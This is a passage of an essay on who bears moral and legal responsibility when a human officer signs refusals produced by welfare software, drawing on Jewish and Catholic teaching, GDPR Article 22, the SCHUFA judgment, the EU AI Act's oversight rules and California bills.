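Jewish law starts from a rule that looks worse for the signer. Normally an agent's act counts as the act of the person who sent him, so a man can buy a field or even betroth a wife through a messenger. But the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, holds that there is no agent for wrongdoing. If someone sends a messenger to do something forbidden, a human court holds the messenger liable, not the sender. To explain why, the Talmud asks whose words one should obey when a master's conflict with his pupil's. By this reasoning, the messenger should have obeyed God rather than the sender.

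A court that applied this rule to the welfare office would turn the moral crumple zone into law, because the city could order wrongful refusals and leave the officer to answer for them. But the Talmud also records a tradition that the sender is guilty before Heaven. Its example is King David, who had his officer Uriah placed where the fighting was fiercest. Enemy soldiers killed Uriah, but the prophet Nathan accused David of killing him.

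The rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing also has limits. A thief who acquires a stolen animal by shutting it in his courtyard is liable, even though the courtyard functions much like an agent. One rabbi explains that the rule applies only to agents who are themselves bound by the commandments, which a courtyard is not. Another explains that it applies only to agents who can choose whether to act, which a courtyard cannot.

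On both answers, a machine is like the courtyard, a comparison that Daniel Nevins, an American rabbi, draws in a responsum (a written answer to a question of Jewish law). Machines cannot set their own goals or refuse orders within their operating limits, he writes in a passage printed in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), so whipping an autonomous vehicle would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Conservative Judaism's law committee approved the responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), by 18 votes to none. In a later summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins says he concluded that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

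The two answers differ on a reviewer who has hardly any freedom. Under the first, the officer is guilty because the moral law binds her however much the city pressures her. Under the second, it matters whether she could really have refused. An officer who fears a bad appraisal is still far freer than a courtyard, which cannot refuse at all. But if the office reversed every override automatically, she would have almost no influence on the outcome, and under the second answer the city would have a weak case for blaming her. Medieval commentators also disagreed about a messenger who doesn't know that his errand is forbidden. Those who excuse him would presumably excuse an officer whom the city had kept from reading the file, and hold the city liable instead.

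Nevins (2019) also looks to the law of damages in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?*, which asks whether a passenger is wholly or partly at fault if the autonomous vehicle he has sent to the shop runs somebody over. He begins with the Torah portion that contains the Bible's laws on damage. Its best-known case is an ox that gores another ox. If the ox has never gored before, the two owners share the loss. If its owner knew that it habitually gored and failed to guard it, he pays in full.

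The biblical law about the ox may be more useful to an applicant than the law of agency, because the owner's liability depends on what he knew about his own property. A city that has just installed the program resembles the owner of an ox with a clean record. After a hundred successful appeals, the city has been warned, and the officer's signature on each refusal doesn't change what it knew. The analogy is an inference from the biblical law, and it doesn't account for the officer's duty to intervene.

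Both religions therefore consider the signer more guilty when she knows a decision is wrong and can refuse it. Both also have grounds for protecting her when the institution has taken away her knowledge or her choice, though the Jewish grounds are in dispute. This protection is hard to use because the institution holds most of the evidence about what she knew and could do. An officer would be in a much better position before a court or a confessor if she had recorded how many minutes she had for each file and which overrides her supervisor reversed than if she remembered only that she was busy.

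### When to refuse to sign

She should also check what she is asserting when she signs. If the form says that she has reviewed the application, signing it unread is a lie, even if the refusal is correct. She doesn't need to know the program's error rate to know that the statement is false, and she can decline to make it without accusing anyone of injustice. If the form says only "processed by", she asserts less, but the applicant may still take it to mean somebody considered his case.

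A reviewer who has read the file and believes the refusal is wrong should not approve it. Doubt is harder, because a reviewer who withholds approval whenever she is unsure will overturn many correct decisions. When she is unsure, her duty depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the mistake. Nevins recalls that in 1983 Soviet sensors falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty sensed that something was wrong and sought confirmation from radar before passing on the alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. He didn't need proof that the sensors were mistaken, because the next step might have been irreversible. But we judge his choice with hindsight, and if the missiles had been real, people would have blamed him for the delay.

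Refusing can also make things worse for the people she wants to protect. If she resigns, the city may replace her with someone who quickly approves every file. Catholic theologians allow a person to continue material cooperation for a serious reason, and correcting the few wrongful refusals she has time to find might be one. That reason covers the files she reads but not her approval of the rest, because only the office benefits from those approvals.

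She could sensibly approve only the refusals she has examined, leave the others open, and tell her manager in writing how many remain. No refusal takes effect without her approval, so people already receiving a benefit would keep it while they waited. New applicants would get no money while they waited, so she might ask the city to pay them provisionally until someone can read their claims. If the city orders her to approve the backlog anyway, its written order will at least show who made the decision.

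Few employees can afford to refuse alone to sign decisions they haven't read. A church that tells officials to refuse can help by paying for a lawyer or helping with the rent of someone who loses her job. Colleagues can help even more, because the city can discipline one officer for working slowly, but if all its officers sign only what they have read, it has to hire more people or give them fewer refusals to sign.

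## Whether permission on conditions hardens into approval

Officers who sign only what they have read can put pressure on a city because no refusal takes effect without their signature. Critics answer that the city might never have bought the program without the rule requiring that signature. In their view, once a legislature permits automated refusals on condition that a person approves each one, people gradually forget the condition, and the program becomes harder to remove than if the rule had never existed.

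The claim that conditional permission hardens into approval is causal, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe the same city both with and without the rule, but the history of similar permissions offers some evidence. European law has restricted decisions made "solely" by computers since 1995, long enough for companies to exploit the wording and for a court to respond. The Catholic Church once accepted nuclear deterrence and the death penalty on conditions, and now rejects both.

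### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the article stops applying as soon as a person takes any part in the decision, so a company can avoid it by hiring someone to approve automated decisions with a click.

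Article 22 of the GDPR permits fully automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when a law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. But if a bank pays a clerk to approve automated loan refusals, it can claim that the decisions aren't fully automated and that it therefore owes its customers nothing under the article.

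In the memorandum accompanying its 1992 proposal for the rule, the European Commission warned that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "abdicating his own responsibilities". The benefits officer in her second month fits this description well. Yet the 1995 directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the GDPR kept that word.

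Data protection authorities then tried to close the gap through guidance. Their joint working party said in 2017 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed this but wanted the guidance strengthened. The working party had distinguished a person who decides on a loan using an automatically produced profile from an algorithm that decides it "without any meaningful human input". A clerk who sees the profile but has no time to read anything else falls somewhere between the two.

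Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, specifies in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. It adds that the organisation should record how far people are involved and at what stage. The benefits officer fails this test because she considers none of the data. But guidance does not bind a court, and an authority has to investigate an office to find out what its reviewers consider.

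### A credit score as a decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

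Article 22 applies only to a decision that automated processing alone produces and that has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that a computer produced the score by itself. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that it plays a determining role in granting credit.

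The judges applied "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation of the score, an earlier step that involved no person, so they didn't have to reinterpret the word. A bank clerk who approved the refusal afterwards could not take the score outside Article 22. If only the bank's act counted, they reasoned, companies could circumvent the article, and the applicant would lose her right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

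The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. In this case, a loosely worded condition slowly led to a stricter limit. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The judgment came in December 2023, 28 years after the directive that introduced the word.

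The welfare office differs because the city both runs the program and employs the officer, whereas the judges were worried about a gap between two companies. Still, the program's mark is much like a score. A computer produces it alone, and by the second month it leads to refusal every time. A lawyer for a refused applicant could reasonably argue that the mark was the decision and that the officer's click came after it.

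The argument's strength depends on evidence. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did with it. Such a finding has the same weakness as an override rate, because careful clerks with an accurate score would also refuse nearly everyone who scored low. A careful office would therefore need records showing that its staff had reached their own conclusions.

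The judgment did not abolish credit scoring either, because the prohibition has exceptions and the judges left it to the German court to examine whether national law authorised the scores. Two months later, the German cabinet responded to the judges' stricter reading of one condition by approving a bill that would have permitted scoring on new conditions, but parliament had not passed it by the election of February 2025.

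### Turning the prohibition into a permission

The European Commission has since proposed a larger change as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision setting out when such decisions are allowed. A company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. The EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to keep the prohibition in principle.

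This is close to what critics of conditional permission predict, because a prohibition with exceptions would become a permission with conditions. But the Commission's reason was to simplify the rules for business, and nothing suggests that it acted because human review had reassured it. Someone who dislikes token signatures might even see an advantage, since a bank that could automate its refusals openly would have less reason to employ a clerk to make them look like human decisions, and the customer would still have a right to human intervention afterwards.

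The outcome is open. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its position, so negotiations on the final text were still to come.

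Article 22 is therefore poor evidence that a requirement of human involvement entrenches automation. American lenders have relied on credit scores for decades with no general federal equivalent. The article may have made automated lending in Europe look more respectable, but lenders had strong commercial reasons to automate anyway. It also eventually gave one refused applicant a way to challenge the company behind her score.

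### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more of the reviewer. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those public authorities use to judge whether someone is entitled to essential benefits. The companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

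Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system recommends decisions for people to make. Few laws draw so directly on a finding from experimental psychology. Lawmakers who thought any signature was enough would have had no reason to include this requirement.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, who study law and AI, doubt that awareness is enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they argue that the Act places the duty mainly on the provider, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. The provider of the welfare program could display a warning about over-reliance each time the officer opened a file, but it could not give her more than four minutes to read the file, because the city sets her caseload. The Act requires the city to assign competent, trained people with authority and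 the necessary support. A court might decide that support includes time, but the Act sets no minimum time per file.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a problem with enforcement. An inspector can check whether the provider displayed the warning, but proving that an officer was unaware of her own bias when she approved a particular refusal is much harder. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and the organisations using their systems be accountable.

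In one area, remote identification from biometric data such as a face, the Act already requires more than awareness. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second reader who cannot see the first one's answer makes it harder to approve a match without checking it. But legislators allowed an exemption for police, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A person wrongly identified by a camera at a border may therefore have no second reader, in one of the settings that most concerned Pope Leo in October.

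The condition for permitting automation became more demanding between the GDPR and the AI Act, moving from any human involvement to oversight by someone who can understand and reverse the output. The AI Act also bans some uses outright, including predicting crimes from profiling alone. This counts against the idea that a legislature that permits automation on conditions loses interest in stricter limits.

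The timetable is better evidence for the critics. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a proposal to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the category that includes welfare programs, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement became law on 27 July, days before the original deadline. A city that buys a program in the meantime can say that Europe has a law on human oversight, although the detailed duties do not yet apply. The delay might also produce better standards, including the references to research that Laux and Ruschemeier want, but by then more offices will have reorganised their work around the software.

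Technology may also weaken the condition. Baum and colleagues, Laux among them, argue that laws such as the AI Act rely on models of oversight that assume a person can intervene at identifiable moments. An AI agent that handles a task through hundreds of small steps offers few such moments. The researchers propose that people set the agent's rules beforehand and inspect the results, an approach they consider arguably compatible with Article 14.

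Approving an agent's rules in advance may be the only practical form of oversight for correspondence and scheduling. In a welfare office, though, an agent might refuse claims under rules a manager approved in January, with nobody considering an applicant's case before the refusal took effect. The manager might have thought harder about those rules than an officer ever did about a file. But if regulators accepted this arrangement as human oversight, the term would also cover a practice that most religious defenders of a human final decision would call delegation.

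### Firing an employee by software

California legislated in 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. Employers can evade this rule in the same way as Article 22, because if a warehouse manager approves forty dismissals in one morning, the AI has not acted alone, even if the manager barely reviewed them.

California legislators had already drafted a remedy in SB 7, a bill they passed in 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software when they disciplined or dismissed workers. If an employer relied primarily on software, a human reviewer would also have had to gather and examine other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations or the worker's personnel file. Doing that for forty people would take a manager more than a morning, and an inspector could ask to see what he had gathered.

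Even a simple requirement can give an injured person a case. California requires a licensed professional to make refusals on medical grounds, so Cigna's patients can argue that a signature after 1.2 seconds breaks the law. If the state had let insurers automate refusals freely, patients could still have complained that particular refusals were wrong, but they would have had a harder time challenging how Cigna made them.

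### The conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence

Religious permissions come with no courts to enforce them, so whether they tighten depends largely on whether later leaders are willing to withdraw them. In a June 1982 message to the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament, John Paul II wrote that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament", though not as an end in itself. He added that people must not be satisfied with this minimum.

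The American bishops developed the judgment in *The Challenge of Peace*, their pastoral letter of 1983, which gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The United States could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans for fighting and winning a prolonged nuclear war. It had to limit itself to enough weapons to deter an attack and stop seeking superiority. The bishops also wanted the government to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

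Officials cared about what the bishops wrote. While the letter was still in draft, President Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote to defend the administration's policy. This supports the critics' assumption that governments value moral approval, but it doesn't show that the approval kept any weapon in service.

In 1986 the bishops of another American church, the United Methodists, refused even conditional acceptance of deterrence and declared that it "cannot receive the church's blessing". If conditional acceptance entrenches a practice, a refusal might weaken it, but the Methodist statement had no obvious effect on American nuclear policy. The comparison is weak because the same government heard both churches at once, but it suggests that neither church's wording affected policy much compared with the government's fear of the Soviet Union.

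The Catholic acceptance of nuclear deterrence lasted about 35 years. The American bishops reviewed their judgment in 1988 and kept it. In 1993, after the Cold War, they called for deeper disarmament. In 2005 the Holy See's representative at the UN, Archbishop Celestino Migliore, said that the Church had never accepted deterrence as permanent and that deterrence was now driving the development of new weapons. On 10 November 2017 Pope Francis told a Vatican conference that the threat of using nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He cited the catastrophic effects of any use and the risk of an accidental detonation.

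Governments had gone some way towards meeting the condition. By the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 15,000 in 2017. But thousands remained, the nuclear states were modernising them, and complete disarmament was not in prospect. Because John Paul II had described deterrence as a "step on the way" to disarmament, his successors could point out that governments had stopped moving towards it.

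Leo has kept Francis's position. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Love (2026) quotes paragraph 194 of *Magnifica humanitas*, which rejects the "widespread yet erroneous belief" that security requires nuclear deterrence. Love, a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the UN, calls the American bishops' letter "now outdated". She adds that a pastoral letter by one bishops' conference ranks far below an encyclical as Catholic teaching.

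That ranking helps explain how the Church could change course, but it is less useful for judging the effects of the original permission. A Catholic officer who joined an American missile crew in 1982 could have served his whole career under the conditional acceptance. He had little reason to ask how high the permission ranked, and unless he checked every few years whether disarmament was advancing, it was in practice an ordinary permission. A permission can harden in this way among the people who rely on it even when the authority that issued it never forgets the condition.

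### From "very rare" to "inadmissible"

The Church's permission for the death penalty narrowed differently. In his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium vitae*, John Paul II allowed execution only in "cases of absolute necessity", when society had no other way to defend itself. He wrote that such cases were "very rare, if not practically non-existent" because prison systems had improved. The Church then added this judgment to its Catechism.

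The exception lasted 23 years, until Francis changed the Catechism in August 2018. It now describes the death penalty as "inadmissible because it is an attack on the inviolability and dignity of the person". Part of his reasoning was a factual claim that modern detention protects the public without depriving the guilty of the chance to reform. He also argued on principle that a person keeps their dignity even after a very serious crime, and that people have come to understand the purpose of punishment differently.

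While the exception lasted, supporters of capital punishment could appeal to it. In 2017 Edward Feser and Joseph Bessette published a book-length Catholic defence of the practice, *By Man Shall His Blood Be Shed*. They could draw on much older Catholic teaching as well as the 1995 wording. But the exception allowed a Catholic governor who wanted to sign a death warrant to say that his was one of the rare cases.

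The exception didn't stop Catholics from seeking abolition. The Philippines, a mostly Catholic country, restored the death penalty in 1993 and abolished it again in 2006 with the support of its bishops, twelve years before the Catechism ruled it out. The 1995 wording may even have helped abolitionists, because a condition that requires a specific reason in each case gives opponents something to dispute. A government that wanted to execute someone had to explain why a prison could not hold him.

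In both Catholic cases, conditional acceptance eventually gave way to rejection. Two cases that ended in rejection cannot show how often this happens, and conditional permissions that became ordinary would be easy to overlook. The medieval Church condemned charging interest on loans but gradually recognised grounds on which a lender could charge something extra. Catholics now routinely hold savings accounts. Whether that was hardening or progress depends on one's view of interest, and people will similarly disagree about welfare software.

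### Supporting a law that only limits a harm

A legislator who wants to ban a practice but lacks the votes may have to choose between a weak rule and none. John Paul II considered such a case in paragraph 73 of *Evangelium vitae*. He held that when parliament cannot repeal a law that permits abortion, a legislator whose absolute personal opposition to abortion is well known may support proposals "aimed at limiting the harm done by such a law" and at reducing its effects on general opinion and public morality. He did not consider this illicit cooperation with an unjust law, because the legislator is trying to limit the evil in it.

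The paragraph is about abortion, and applying it to automated decisions is an inference. It fits best where a practice is wrong in itself, and Leo holds that entrusting lethal decisions to machines is wrong in this way. A government that wanted to ban autonomous weapons but could get only a treaty requiring human control might use this reasoning to support the treaty, provided it said publicly that it still wanted the ban. Software that helps an official reach her own decision needs no such justification, since the Church does not object to it.

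Whether an oversight rule in a welfare office qualifies under paragraph 73 depends on what it replaces. Suppose a city's program already refuses claims without human involvement, and only 40 of 100 legislators would vote to stop it. One of the 40 could support a bill requiring an officer to read every marked file, because it would limit a harm she cannot yet abolish. In another city, officers still decide every claim themselves, and a software company is lobbying for a bill that would let its program propose refusals if an officer approves them. The two bills might have identical wording, but the second would bring automation into decisions that officers now make themselves, so paragraph 73 gives no reason to vote for it.

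A bill must also actually reduce the harm, and review by overloaded officers may not do that. A legislator who knows that the bill provides no money for staff can hardly claim to be limiting the harm, unless she has good reason to expect that the money will follow or that applicants will use the rule in court, as Cigna's patients did.

The reference to general opinion and public morality bears on the fig-leaf charge because John Paul II wanted the legislator to consider how a compromise would affect people's moral judgment, as well as how many acts it would prevent. A bill that led voters to believe somebody was reading every file would harm that judgment even if it prevented a few wrongful refusals. To counter that effect, the legislator would have to keep telling people that the bill was inadequate while asking her colleagues to vote for it.

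A politician who calls a compromise a poor substitute for a ban may not be invited to negotiate the next one, because her party wants its members to praise what it has just negotiated. But if supporters of a ban stop mentioning it once the compromise passes, voters will reasonably assume that the compromise was what those supporters wanted. Churches can criticize the compromise more freely than politicians can, since they have no seats to lose.

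### Where the comparison with AI fails

Leo compares AI with nuclear weapons. According to Love, when Leo presented *Magnifica humanitas* on 25 May 2026, he recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that AI, too, "needs to be disarmed", by which he meant freeing it from uses that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. In paragraph 110 he adds that regulating it is not enough. But he does not compare the requirement of a human decision with the old acceptance of deterrence, or with the exception for executions. Those comparisons are inferences from the histories, and they fail in several respects.

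The Church wants to end nuclear weapons and executions, but it does not want to end the use of diagnostic software. If hospitals still use such software under a doctor's supervision in 35 years, that will not prove that a temporary permission has hardened into approval, because the permission was never temporary. A long-lasting compromise would resemble the one on deterrence only where the Church regards delegation as wrong in itself, as with killing.

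Compliance is also harder to see. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and outsiders can estimate their warheads. Each execution involves a named person on a particular date, and someone reports it in most countries that carry out executions openly. But a government may have hundreds of offices where officials approve a program's output, and outsiders can't tell from the approvals how many of them an official considered. Because the evidence was largely public, Migliore could say in 2005 that deterrence was preventing disarmament. A bishop who wanted to say the same about oversight in welfare offices would first need their records.

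Whether a permission hardens may also depend on what happens to the alternative while it lasts. Better prisons made executions less necessary, so the exception applied to fewer cases. Software tends to have the opposite effect, because an office that relies on it employs fewer people who can do the work without it. Suppose a city's program marks 960 files a day. Eight officers can approve them all in an eight-hour day if they spend four minutes on each file, but the city needs 40 officers if they spend twenty. If it keeps only eight, then in five years it may have lost most of the staff who knew how to assess a claim. A council that wanted to drop the program would first have to recruit and train their replacements, whatever anyone thought about the morality of automation.

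This is probably a stronger form of hardening than any change in public opinion, and it can happen without the rule. With no rule at all, the city might keep no officers. A rule that requires only a signature preserves eight jobs and little skill, while one that requires someone to read each file preserves 40 people who can still assess a claim, which keeps it possible to remove the program later. The critics are right to fear dependence, but that is a reason to support a demanding rule and object only to a merely formal one.

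The deterrence case suggests a further safeguard, a permission that lapses unless the institution shows progress. A council could allow the program for three years and renew it only if tests showed that the officers were catching wrongful refusals. Agencies would then have to meet the burden of proof that Green places on them at each renewal. By the third year, however, the city might depend on the program and the council might extend the deadline, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk systems a few days before they were due to apply. The council could reduce that risk by forbidding the city to cut its trained staff until the program had passed, although this would delay the savings the city bought it to achieve.
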